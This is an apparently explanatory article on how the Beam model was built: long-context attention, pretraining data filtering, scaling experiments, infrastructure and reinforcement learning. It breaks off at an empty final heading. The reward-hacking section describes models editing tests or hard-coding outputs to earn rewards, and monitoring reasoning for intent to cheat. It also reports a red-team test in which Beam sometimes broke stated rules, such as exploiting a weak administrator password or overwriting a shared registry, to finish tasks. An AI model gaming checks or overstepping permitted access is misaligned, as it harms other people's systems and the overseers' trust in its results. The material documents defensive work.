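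A global layer can still get some information about order. The local layers have already mixed each token with its neighbors, so the vector for "dog" can differ between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Each token can also attend only to earlier ones, so later tokens have more text to average over, which gives an indirect clue to position. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that such implicit clues can work better than an explicit encoding in long contexts. Meta uses the same combination in a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that it lets the context extend beyond the lengths used in training.

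Length causes a second problem, which removing the position encoding doesn't solve. Softmax weights add up to 1, so a relevant token has to compete with all the others. Suppose that its score is 10 and every other token's score is 0. Its weight is then:

*a* = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + *n* − 1)

If one token scores 10 and all others score 0, that token gets 73% of the attention weight in a text of 8,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of a million. Normalizing queries and keys can worsen this dilution because it limits how high a score can go. Raschka also lists query scaling for Beam, which in similar designs multiplies each query by a factor that grows slowly with its position. In this example, a factor of 1.48 would raise the score to 14.8 and restore the weight to 73%. But the irrelevant tokens in a real text don't all score exactly 0, and scaling also raises the scores of misleading matches.

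### What mid-training adds

A model that can process a million tokens still needs training on long texts to use them well. Training only on short texts gives it no practice at ignoring hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens or at choosing between two similar passages that are far apart.

Developers postpone most of this practice until after pretraining because long sequences require more computation per token. By the estimate above, a token in a million-token training sequence takes on average about 3.4 times as much computation in Beam as one in a short sequence. With 52 global layers, the ratio would be nearly 15. Very long documents are also scarce, and most of what a model learns about language and facts doesn't require them.

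Other developers have also extended the context after pretraining. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* lists a context of 8,192 tokens in pretraining and 512,000 after extension. SubQ, which develops long-context models, started from an existing open-weight model, changed its attention and extended the context in stages to 262,000, 512,000, one million and two million tokens. It then trained the model on about a trillion more tokens of naturally long material.

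Naturally long material matters because the training objective is still to predict the next token. If a developer fills a million-token sequence with thousands of unrelated web pages, earlier pages hardly help predict later ones, and the model learns little about using distant text. In a code repository, a function call may depend on a definition in another file, 300,000 tokens earlier. Attending to that definition helps the model predict the function's arguments, so training strengthens this long-range attention. Novels, legal records and long technical manuals contain similar connections.

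Training on long texts also serves the other aim of mid-training, better reasoning, because a model that reasons by writing out its steps has to keep using what it wrote earlier. Aakanksha Chowdhery, a researcher at Reflection, had argued for this kind of approach in an interview for The TWIML AI Podcast, *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025). She said that post-training techniques alone are not enough for good agents, and that the training data, the training objective and attention itself also need to change to support long reasoning and planning.

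IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports similar results for Granite-3.3-8B. After mid-training, the model gradually learned during reinforcement learning to solve difficult math and coding problems it had failed at the start. The researchers also found that mid-training worked best on models that had already learned to process long sequences. It is harder to tell how much Beam gained from mid-training, because the finished model's benchmark scores also include the effects of reinforcement learning.

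### Supported and effective length

Beam's configuration allows a context of 1,048,576 tokens, according to Raschka. This is its supported length, meaning the software will accept a text of that size. A model's effective length, the length up to which it uses a text about as well as a short one, can be much shorter.

Reflection claims that Beam has a one-million-token context. According to Park's review of the October 5 announcement, mid-training extended Beam's effective context to that length, but rollouts in reinforcement learning had a maximum length of 256,000 tokens. Beam therefore learned to carry out tasks, use tools and recover from mistakes in texts up to about a quarter of its supported length. On longer texts, it depends on mid-training and on those skills carrying over.

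Abilities learned at shorter context lengths may carry over fairly well to the one-million-token window. The local layers work the same way at any length, and the global layers have no position encoding that could take on unfamiliar values. But an agent that has been working for 600,000 tokens faces problems that next-token prediction barely covers, such as noticing that it already tried a solution 400,000 tokens ago. A single question about a large repository is probably a safer use of the full window than a very long agent session.

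Many developers avoid long sessions. In *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox*, Zhang (2026) writes that models get worse on long inputs and that agents lose track halfway through complex tasks, but still argues that models need contexts of more than a million tokens. Developers usually respond to these problems with context management, in which software summarizes or removes older material to keep the model's input short. Reflection used context management with Beam on two search benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, so those scores don't show how well Beam uses its full window.

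Results for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has a similar mix of layers and the same supported context length, show how large the gap can be. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* reports two tests that fill the input with a long list of links between points in a network. In the "parents" test, the model must find every point that links directly to a given one. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) test, it must follow links outward for several steps.

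| Input length (tokens) | Parents | BFS |
|---|---|---|
| 512,000 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The previous version, MiMo-V2-Pro, scored 0.00 on both tests at a million tokens. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores much higher, but its score on each test still drops by about a third between half a million and a million tokens. It also does worse at following several links than at finding direct ones, even at half a million tokens.

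Beam could have similar trouble with chains of distant facts. One global layer has to find the first fact before a later global layer can use it to look for the second, so nine global layers allow only a few such steps in the calculation for one token. Beam can get around this by writing down intermediate results and starting the next search from them, but that uses more tokens, and each result has to be right.

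A simple retrieval test, in which a model has to find one odd sentence in a long text, would show little about Beam's effective context length. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* describes three broader sets of tests. RULER tests retrieval and questions that require linking several facts, BABILong tests reasoning over extremely long documents, and HELMET tests a range of practical tasks.

The most informative comparison for Beam would use the same task at 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 and one million tokens, with the relevant passages in different places and some misleading near-matches among them. A steady decline in performance would suggest that searching more text is generally harder, while a sharp drop just after 256,000 tokens would suggest that the skills from reinforcement learning don't carry over to longer texts. Testers would also need to include agent tasks that depend on a detail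 from early in the session, with context management switched off, because answering one question about a long document doesn't require a model to keep track of its own work.

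## Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens

In pretraining, Beam learned to predict the next token. Reflection reports Beam's prediction error in bits per byte, which is the total error on a text divided by the text's length in bytes. This measure allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Each training sequence was 16,384 tokens long and could contain several documents, but each token could attend only to earlier tokens in its own document.

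### The mixture

The *Beam Model Technical Report* divides the training text into five categories. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Category | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.65 | 8.44 | 35.5% | 2.32 |
| English web | 5.52 | 8.33 | 35.0% | 1.51 |
| STEM | 2.69 | 5.68 | 23.9% | 2.11 |
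| Multilingual web | 1.67 | 1.19 | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| All | 13.73 | 23.80 | 100% | 1.73 |

The 23.8 trillion tokens include a lot of repetition. Reflection had 13.7 trillion different tokens. It used its code and STEM text more than twice on average and left out part of its multilingual text. This mix suits a model for programming and technical reasoning, but Beam may be weaker in languages other than English.

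The web text came from commercial suppliers that Reflection doesn't name and from part of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The pretraining chapter doesn't give a cutoff date for the data or the amount of synthetic text, which is text written by other models. Reflection does describe using several open models to rewrite and generate material for mid-training. Users can estimate the cutoff by asking Beam about dated events, but they can't identify the suppliers or measure the synthetic share this way.

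### Filtering web pages

Reflection began with 245 billion web pages. Removing pages with identical text left 97 billion. Developers usually then apply general rules that discard pages with, for example, too many symbols or too few common words. These rules work badly on technical pages, where formulas and code can look like noise. Reflection calculated that these rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it eventually kept, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

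It therefore sorted the pages first. Small classifiers picked out math, code and other STEM pages, and a language detector split the rest into English and non-English. Each group then went through its own filters. The table shows how many trillions of tokens remained after each step, excluding non-English pages.

| Group | After sorting | Near-duplicates removed | After rules | After quality classifiers |
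|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 |
| STEM | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Math | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Reflection kept about a third of the math and STEM text but less than 7% of the general English text.

To choose the rules, Reflection had a language model score thousands of sample pages in each group from 0 to 4. It then rated each possible rule by its efficiency:

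efficiency = (average score after − average score before) / share of tokens removed

A rule that raises the average from 1.5 to 1.8 by removing a fifth of the tokens has an efficiency of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Reflection checked what each promising rule would remove before adopting it, and stopped adding rules when the remaining ones would have removed too much text for the improvement they brought.

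For the last step, a language model labeled several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and Reflection trained a small classifier to predict those labels. On new pages, the classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 95% of the time, compared with 60% for a widely used public classifier from the DCLM project. That test favors Reflection's classifier, because the same language model labeled the test pages. In a more convincing test, Reflection trained small models on English web text ranked by each classifier. The models trained with the DCLM ranking needed 1.35 times as much computation to reach the same error on general web text.

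Reflection kept the top 45% of the English text that had passed the rules and repeated the best of it about twice. In smaller tests, the best share to keep grew from the top 15% for the smallest models to the top 30% for the largest, presumably because a longer run would otherwise repeat the same pages too often. The final run was much longer than any of these tests, so the 45% is an extrapolation.

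### Code and scanned documents

The code data came from web pages about programming, source files, and notebooks, which mix code with notes and results. Reflection discarded files with restrictive licenses, and when the same file appeared in several repositories, it kept the copy from the most popular one. It also removed machine-generated code, bundled copies of other people's libraries, and files that were mostly raw data.

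Reflection set the remaining filters' thresholds separately for each programming language, based on the distribution of file sizes, line lengths and the proportion of letters in that language's files. Python lines are conventionally short, for example, while HTML lines can be very long, so a single limit would either let through bad Python or discard good HTML. Finally, Reflection reduced the share of overrepresented languages and of configuration files and other formats that a model can learn little from. It hasn't published the thresholds or each language's share.

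A large part of the training text came from PDFs. Reflection converted them with an optical character recognition (OCR) model, which reads an image of a page and writes out its text, tables and equations. Such models sometimes get stuck, repeating a line or counting upward for pages, especially when the scan is blank or unclear. Reflection's detector for these failures caught 99.3% of the severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. A separate filter used the page image to identify blank pages, since the OCR model could produce text even for an empty page. Reflection found that better documents and processing improved results about as much as more data did, mainly in math and STEM.

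### Duplicates and benchmark questions

Reflection removed duplicates within each source and across the whole mixture. After discarding exact copies, the software made a compact fingerprint of each document from its short overlapping runs of tokens. It compared documents with similar fingerprints token by token and dropped the lower-ranked one if they were similar enough. Reflection then repeated much of the remaining data, and removing duplicates first let it decide which documents the model would see twice. Otherwise the most widely copied pages would have been repeated most.

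In a separate check for benchmark questions, Reflection removed any training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item. A 100-token question has 88 such runs. If they are all different, 27 matches are enough to remove a document, and copying 39 consecutive tokens from the question would produce that many. The check should catch most direct copies, even inside a very long document. It would miss most translations and thorough paraphrases, as well as questions from any benchmark that Reflection hadn't included.

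Reflection also filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" material and removed sensitive personal data. It plans to add filters for individual types of harm in future training, which suggests that it didn't use any on Beam's pretraining data.

### Testing changes on smaller models

A full-size run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so Reflection tested its choices on what it calls a scaling ladder, the series of prototypes that Deutscher described in October. The models ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, with Beam's 23 billion as the last step. Within each experiment, every model had the same number of training tokens per active parameter. If that ratio matched Beam's, the smallest model needed about one six-thousandth of Beam's training computation and the 6-billion model about 7%, because smaller models also trained on proportionally less data.

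Reflection first trained a baseline at several sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the training computation, *L* is the error on text the model hasn't seen, *b* is negative, and *c* is the level the error approaches but never reaches. To judge a change, Reflection read off the curve how much computation the baseline would need to match the new error, and divided that by the computation the changed version had used:

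compute efficiency = (1/*C*) × ((*L* − *c*)/*a*)^(1/*b*)

Suppose *a* = 0.1, *b* = −0.1 and *c* = 0.4. With one unit of computation, the baseline has an error of 0.5. If a change lowers this to 0.499, its compute efficiency is 0.99^(−10), or 1.11. The baseline would need 11% more computation to reach the same error, so even a tiny improvement can be worthwhile. Reflection treated differences in compute efficiency under 5% as noise and found that models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters provided little useful information.

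Reflection adopted a change only if it reliably improved efficiency across model sizes without harming stability or other test results. A change's benefit can shrink as models get larger, and the trend across several sizes gives some warning of this. Occasionally, Reflection trained the next-largest model with many accepted changes combined, which exposed changes that worked separately but not together.

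Repeated data could also have made the small tests misleading. Suppose that a source has one trillion tokens and the final run will use it twice. A test model trained on a tenth as many tokens would need only 0.2 trillion from that source, so none of its documents would repeat, and a small, excellent source would look more useful than it would be in the final run. Reflection therefore reduced the source in proportion to the test. In this example, the test model would get only 0.1 trillion tokens of the source and train on them twice.

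The ladder also provided the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes computation. Reflection used this formula for the best peak value:

*η* = *k* × *N*^(−*α*) × *D*^(−0.32) × *B*^0.5

*N* is the number of active parameters (excluding the vocabulary), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B* is the number of tokens per step. Reflection fitted *k* and *α* to its small runs and took the other two exponents from earlier research. Doubling the training tokens, for example, lowers the best peak learning rate by about 20%.

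Beam Base's final error matched the prediction from the ladder, which is good evidence that the small models were a useful guide. Reflection's graph also shows Beam Base equaling or beating comparable open base models on code and web text. That comparison is weaker evidence, because Reflection assembled the test text itself and may have chosen text similar to its training data.

Reflection also uses the name Beam Base for the model it compares with other companies' base models on benchmarks. It credits mid-training for some of that model's results, so the model had evidently been through mid-training too, which added 950 billion tokens and sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. The scores therefore don't measure the effect of pretraining alone.

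### The optimizer and number formats

The learning rate warmed up to 0.00076 over the first 0.75% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to a thousandth of that peak. Going by Reflection's figures for the warm-up, each training step used about 50 million tokens, so the whole run took about 473,000 steps.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, was AdamC. It is a variant of Adam, which bases each change on running averages of recent gradients (the directions that would reduce the error). For a matrix of parameters *W*, one step is:

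*W*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *s*²*λ*)*W*ₜ − *sηU*ₜ

*U* is Adam's proposed change, *η* is the peak learning rate, and *s* is the current learning rate as a fraction of the peak. The term with *λ* is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The changes tend to make the matrix larger and the decay makes it smaller, so its overall size settles where the two balance:

|*W*| ≈ *η*|*U*| / √(2*λ*)

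The learning-rate schedule *s* cancels out, so the matrix stays about the same size while the learning rate falls. In the more common AdamW, the decay is proportional to *s* instead of *s*², so the balance point shifts throughout the run.

Most of the calculation used the 16-bit format BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A BF16 number changed by 0.1% rounds back to its original value, and many training steps make changes that small. Reflection therefore kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and used 32 bits for other sensitive parts, including the running vector that each layer adds to.

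That vector can grow too large, because 104 parts across Beam's 52 layers each add to it. If the additions were independent and of similar size, the vector would end up about ten times as large as one of them. Reflection divides the sum after *n* parts by √*n*, which keeps its size steady.

### The cluster and the computation

Reflection pretrained Beam in 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. These come in racks of 72, with very fast connections inside each rack. Reflection used 64 GPUs in each of 96 racks and kept the other eight in each rack as spares, running less important work on them.

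Reflection doesn't name the cluster's supplier, but SpaceX is the most likely candidate. According to FutureSearch, Reflection's rented capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus came online in June 2026 at roughly $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that rate, the $6.3 billion deal would last 42 months. FutureSearch thought June was too late for Reflection to finish a flagship model within a quarter. But pretraining took only about three weeks, mid-training four days and large-scale reinforcement learning four weeks, so all three could have fit between June and October. Nebius is also possible, since Reflection's deal with it dates from July.

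At six operations per active parameter for each token, and leaving out the small contribution from attention, the estimated total for the run is:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The run took 3.23 million GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged 287 trillion operations per second. Reflection's less precise figure of "under four weeks" would mean at most 4.13 million GPU-hours, and therefore at least 225 trillion operations per second for each GPU.

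The table compares the estimate with Reflection's own measurements and the hardware's peak speed for dense 16-bit calculation.

| Measure | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2,250 | 100% |
| Training at full speed | 473 | 21% |
| Average while training | 405 | 18% |
| Average over all 21.9 days (estimate) | 287 | 13% |

Even at full speed, the GPUs did about a fifth of the computation they theoretically could. The mixture-of-experts design is probably part of the reason, because it involves many small matrices and constant traffic between GPUs. An easier loss to fix came from a piece of normalization software that slowed communication between GPUs. Replacing it made each step 10% faster.

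Beam was trained on about 47 tokens per total parameter, or about 1,000 per active parameter. A common rule of thumb for dense models is that around 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often go well beyond that because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Beam exceeds 20 by either count, but the rule wasn't made for sparse models, and it's unclear which count to use. These ratios include repeated tokens, and they fall to 27 and about 590 if only unique tokens are counted. They are more useful for comparing similar models. Trinity Large, trained on 17 trillion tokens, has ratios of about 43 and 1,300, so the two companies made broadly similar choices.

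### Bad data, rollbacks and downtime

A batch of corrupted or very repetitive text can make the error spike and the parameters worse. The usual remedy is to load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and optimizer) from before the spike, skip the bad batch and continue training.

Before training began, Reflection wrote out the data in the exact order the model would train on it and recorded the source document of every token, so engineers could trace a spike to particular documents. They could also replace the data the model hadn't trained on yet without disturbing the rest, and Reflection did this when it relaunched the run for the last 20% of steps. To prevent some spikes, it cut long documents into pieces and scattered them through the data, so that a single document couldn't dominate several batches in a row.

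Two on-call engineers received automatic alerts when the error or the gradients departed sharply from their recent average. Collecting a full set of measurements from 6,000 GPUs originally took about 15 seconds, several times as long as a training step. Reflection built its own system that cut this to about one second, which made it practical to record the measurements every 10 steps instead of every 100.

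It is unclear how often bad data forced a rollback. Reflection describes tracing spikes to bad documents in small experiments for mid-training, and it lists "dataset issues" among miscellaneous causes of failure across pretraining and reinforcement learning, without further details. The pretraining rollbacks it describes followed crashes. Reflection saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps, so a crash usually erased at most about 12 minutes of completed work.

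The run had to recover from crashes 103 times, or about once every five hours. The median time from a failure to the next completed step was 9.7 minutes, but training then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had fully recovered.

Steps that counted toward the final model took up 77% of the run's time. According to Reflection's table, this figure includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes, but its speed measurements fit better if those days are excluded. In that case, the run lost about 4.6 days to failures. Recovering from 103 interruptions at the median recovery time would take less than a day, and repeating lost work would take perhaps half a day more, so a few long outages probably caused most of the loss. Reflection mentions power failures that disabled its entire fleet and a software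 bug that left jobs hanging when a network card failed.

The cluster had significant downtime, but the run became much more reliable after the relaunch, which included better hardware checks and a different checkpoint schedule. Productive time rose from 73.2% to 92.3% in the last 3.4 days, when the run still lost about six hours. Reflection reports the 92.3% and the full-speed figure of 21% in the introduction to its technical report, and gives the lower averages in the infrastructure chapter.

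## The reinforcement learning run

Reflection spent about twice as many GPU-hours on reinforcement learning (RL) as on pretraining. Pretraining and mid-training give a model broad knowledge, but as Microsoft AI (2026) wrote of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, they don't determine how it should behave, how it solves long tasks or how much computation it uses on an answer.

The main RL run lasted four weeks and produced a specialist model for coding, reasoning and agent work. Beam then learned from this specialist and from a second one that Reflection trained for conversation and safety.

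The agentic specialist started with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. An earlier version of Reflection's model attempted some of the tasks, and Reflection kept the correct, well-executed attempts as examples to imitate. The specialist learned the conversation format, tool-call syntax and some basic reasoning habits from these examples. Without them, many early rollouts would have failed for trivial reasons, such as a malformed command.

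### One training cycle

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in an open-source program. The training system starts several rollouts of the same task, each in its own sandbox with a copy of the code from before the real fix. The model writes its reasoning and then a command, for example to search the files or run a test. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the model's context, and the model continues from there. The rollout ends when the model submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) or runs out of its token budget, which counts as a failure. Reflection has its own harness, called Mirror, but doesn't say in its account of the run which harness it used for training.

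The system then applies the patch to a clean copy of the code in a second sandbox and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. If they pass, another model checks the patch for cheating. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for length.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the learning algorithm as "GRPO-style". GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, judges each rollout against the others on the same task. In its usual form, rollout *i* with reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage:

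*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The parameters *θ* then change in this direction:

Δ*θ* ∝ Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *π*(*y*ᵢ), over the rollouts in the group

Here *π*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to everything it wrote in rollout *i*, and ∇ log *π*(*y*ᵢ) is the direction that would raise that probability fastest. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

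If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, leaving aside the deduction for length.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The rare success gets three times as much weight as each failure. If three of the four had succeeded, the single failure would have had an advantage of −1.73. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero.

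Every token the model wrote in attempt 2 gets the same advantage of 1.73, including those in any mistaken steps before it found the bug. A useful step becomes more likely only because it appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones across many groups. RL therefore needs a lot of compute, since a rollout of tens of thousands of tokens yields a single number to learn from.

The method also depends on choosing tasks of the right difficulty. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a task, only about 4% of four-attempt groups contain both a success and a failure, compared with 88% if it has a 50% chance. Reflection therefore removed tasks that the model almost always or almost never solved. It started with several million tasks from open-source collections, commercial suppliers and its own generators, and kept nearly one million.

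### The tasks and how Reflection checked them

| Task type | What the model had to produce | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Changes to a code repository | Hidden tests |
| Terminal use | Files, results or a working system | Scripts that inspect the outcome |
| Mathematics | A number or formula | Algebra software compares it with a reference answer |
| Science | A short answer | A judge model compares it with a reference answer |
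| Competitive programming | A complete program in Python or C++ | Every test must pass within a time limit |
| Web search | A short answer from online research | Exact match, then a judge model |
| Professional work | Reports, spreadsheets and presentations | A judge model scores a list of criteria |

Most of these checks gave no partial credit. Even for professional work, a threshold converted the judge's scores to 1 or 0.

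Reflection built many of the software tasks from changes that programmers had made to real projects. An agent reconstructed each project as it was before the change and wrote a program to run the tests. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the new. For other tasks, an agent removed a whole feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it from a description.

A task can pass these checks and still be unfair. Its tests might require a function name that isn't in the instructions, so a good solution would fail, or they might be so loose that an incomplete solution passes. Reflection used two auditing agents to look for these faults. One tried to write a reasonable solution that the tests would reject, and the other tried to write a bad one that they would accept.

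Terminal tasks also had to pass a simpler consistency test. A reference solution had to earn the full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five.

Small ambiguities in math and science questions can make the reward unreliable, even though the answers look easier to check. If the reference answer is 3.5 m/s, a judge might accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s one time and reject it the next. The model would then earn different rewards for the same correct reasoning. Reflection rewrote such questions to specify the units, the precision and any physical constants. It also removed questions with easily guessed answers, including yes-or-no questions and those with very common answers such as 0, 1 or π. A lucky guess earns as much reward as a derivation and uses fewer tokens, so these questions could have taught the model to guess.

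For web search, the model had one tool that returned search results and another that opened pages. Reflection dropped questions that a model could answer from memory, since they would give no practice at searching. It also dropped questions that depended on pages the tools couldn't reach.

The mixture of tasks changed five times during the run. The model trained only on math, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of the way through, then only on software engineering until 65%. Web search and a harder set of software tasks entered the mixture at 83%.

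### Defenses against reward hacking

A model trained with reinforcement learning learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the designers wanted. For example, a coding model can pass its tests by editing them, or by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Such reward hacking is a particular danger in long training runs, because a trick becomes more likely each time it earns a reward.

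Reflection first tried to remove opportunities to cheat. For terminal tasks, it gave an adversarial agent a catalog of known tricks and had it try to earn the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. If the agent succeeded, Reflection discarded the task. Some terminal tasks originally ran the checker in the same environment as the model, but Reflection moved away from this design because it was too easy to exploit. For software tasks, Reflection deleted the later history of each repository, where the model could have found the real fix. It also graded the patch in a separate sandbox, which kept the model from tampering with the checker. For web search, it blocked pages that listed the questions with their answers.

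The next defense was the judge that examined software and terminal solutions after they had passed their tests. If it found a hack, the rollout lost its reward for correctness but kept its deduction for length, so a hack earned no more than a failed solution. The system could also treat a rollout as failed if the judge didn't respond after several tries, so that an unreviewed solution wouldn't earn a reward. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during the run as the model found new hacks, so some hacks probably earned rewards before anyone noticed them. Reflection doesn't report how often the judge caught hacks.

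The judge saw only the final patch. Reflection separately monitored the model's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but didn't use the results in the reward. Penalizing such reasoning could teach a model to stop mentioning its intentions while still cheating, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating.

The security firm Gray Swan later tested Beam on tasks where the model could take a forbidden shortcut. The results were mixed:

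| Situation | Episodes in which Beam crossed the line |
|---|---|
| An internal forum offered an insecure fix that passed the tests | 6 of 44 |
| An authorization bug allowed a shortcut that harmed others | 1 of 5 |
| A weak administrator password allowed such a shortcut | 3 of 5 |
| Only overwriting a shared package registry would unblock the task | 3 of 5 |
| A hacking exercise was solvable within the permitted area | 0 of 5 |
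| The same kind of exercise was solvable only by leaving that area | 4 of 5 |

Beam also never leaked secret credentials in ten episodes that gave it the chance. Most situations had only five episodes, so the exact rates are very uncertain. But Beam clearly does sometimes break a stated rule to finish a task, especially when there is no permitted way to finish it. That is a plausible side effect of training that rewards completed tasks, although the test can't show which training stage caused it. Reflection's defenses were mostly against attempts to fool the checker, while many of Gray Swan's situations involved harm to other people's systems.

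### The scale of the run

Reflection used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for four weeks:

10,500 × 28 × 24 ≈ 7.1 million GPU-hours

The reinforcement learning run used about 2.2 times the 3.23 million GPU-hours of pretraining. Most of that time went into generating rollouts rather than updating the model. At its largest, the system had 8,576 GPUs generating rollouts and 1,920 updating the parameters. Even if all 1,920 had worked for the full four weeks, they would have used only 1.3 million GPU-hours, or 40% of the pretraining total.

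Reflection's headline figure of more than 100 million rollouts includes preliminary test runs and the later stage that merged the specialists. Reflection attributes more than 80 million to the twelve production jobs. Each rollout therefore used an average of about four GPU-minutes by the headline figure, or about five by the lower one. The typical rollout lasted longer, about 12 minutes, because each GPU worked on many rollouts at once and all of them spent time waiting for tools.

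The sandboxes ran on ordinary processors. Marshall reported that this fleet peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs (rented shares of processor cores) in 23 clusters on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Reflection used so many clusters partly because the system started sandboxes faster than a single cluster's control software could manage. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes in all, but this total includes evaluations and experiments, so dividing it by the number of rollouts doesn't show how many sandboxes each rollout needed.

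Sandboxes also need some network access because agents often have to install software. Reflection sent many of the download requests to its own copies of public software libraries. This reduced the load on outside services and made it easier to block sites that could reveal an answer.

### Training while rollouts are still running

The simplest way to organize RL is to generate a batch of rollouts, wait for all of them to finish, update the parameters and repeat. This works badly for agents because some rollouts take far longer than others. About 2% of Reflection's rollouts took more than an hour. In roughly one training step out of five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours, and waiting for it would have left thousands of GPUs mostly idle.

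Reflection used asynchronous RL instead, in which generation and training run at the same time. Prime Intellect, another company that trains models with large-scale RL, calls this the only practical way to scale RL efficiently for long agent tasks. When enough rollouts were ready, the training GPUs updated the parameters and sent them to the generating GPUs. Each transfer took about 12 seconds, and unfinished rollouts continued with the new parameters.

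As a result, the model often trains on text that an older version generated. A rollout might begin under version 100 and end under version 104, and the trainer might use it to produce version 107. On average, the parameters that generated a token were five versions older than the ones it helped update. If the gap becomes too large, training corrects mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

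Comparing rollouts in groups adds to the delay. The system can't calculate a rollout's advantage until the other rollouts in its group have been scored, so one that finishes in ten minutes may have to wait an hour for the rest. Reflection found that differences in how long rollouts in the same group took contributed most to the delay. It set a deadline for each type of task, discarded rollouts that missed it, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished. It also started fewer rollouts when the gap between model versions grew, and more when the training GPUs were short of data.

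Each parameter update also leaves the KV cache out of date, because the old parameters produced its contents. Recalculating the cache after every update would waste a lot of work, so Reflection let the model finish its current turn with the old cache and recalculated it at the start of the next turn.

### When the two systems disagree

The generating and training systems run different software, so they can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. This is called training-inference mismatch. Outdated parameters add to the difference. The importance ratio measures the total effect for one token:

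*ρ* = probability from the training system / probability from the generating system

If the generating system gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training system gives it 0.25, *ρ* is 1.25, meaning the current model would produce this token 1.25 times as often as the older one. A training method can correct for this by multiplying the token's contribution by 1.25.

The correction becomes unreliable for long texts because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. The average difference in Beam's run was 0.0085 in the logarithm of a token's probability, or less than 1%. If every difference went in the same direction, the ratio for a 1,000-token passage would be e^8.5, or about 4,900. Differences in random directions would mostly cancel, typically leaving a factor of around 1.3. Many methods limit how large the ratio can get, but it's unclear whether Reflection's does because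 the company hasn't published its full formula.

Reflection focused on preventing differences between the two systems. One consistent difference came from nucleus sampling, in which the generating system kept only the smallest set of most likely tokens with a combined probability of at least 99% at each position. In a 10,000-token rollout, this excludes as many as 100 improbable choices, any of which could ruin a command or misdirect the reasoning.

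If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.145, the rest total 0.005. The generating system keeps only those three and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so the first becomes 0.603. A training system that considers the whole vocabulary still uses 0.60, and the ratio of its probability to the generating system's is 0.995. This error always goes in the same direction, so over 1,000 such tokens it would reduce the combined ratio to 0.007. To avoid this, Reflection recorded which tokens the generating system had kept at each position, and the training system rescaled the probabilities over the same set.

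The other remedies were routing replay, which makes both systems use the same experts for each token, and 32-bit arithmetic in the most sensitive parts of the model. Reflection measured the remaining mismatch with the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio and is zero when the two systems agree completely. The median was 0.00022 during normal training and 0.000087 just after a restart, when both systems had the same parameters. This suggests software differences caused about 40% of the remaining mismatch and outdated parameters caused the rest.

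Training remained stable under these conditions. The size of the gradient showed no lasting drift, and its 99th percentile was less than twice its median. The model also kept producing varied responses, which the group comparisons require. The typical probability of a token in its reasoning went from 53% to 50%, so it continued to explore different ways to reach an answer. It became much more certain of the final answers themselves, where the typical token probability rose from 78% to 94%.

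### Recovering from failures

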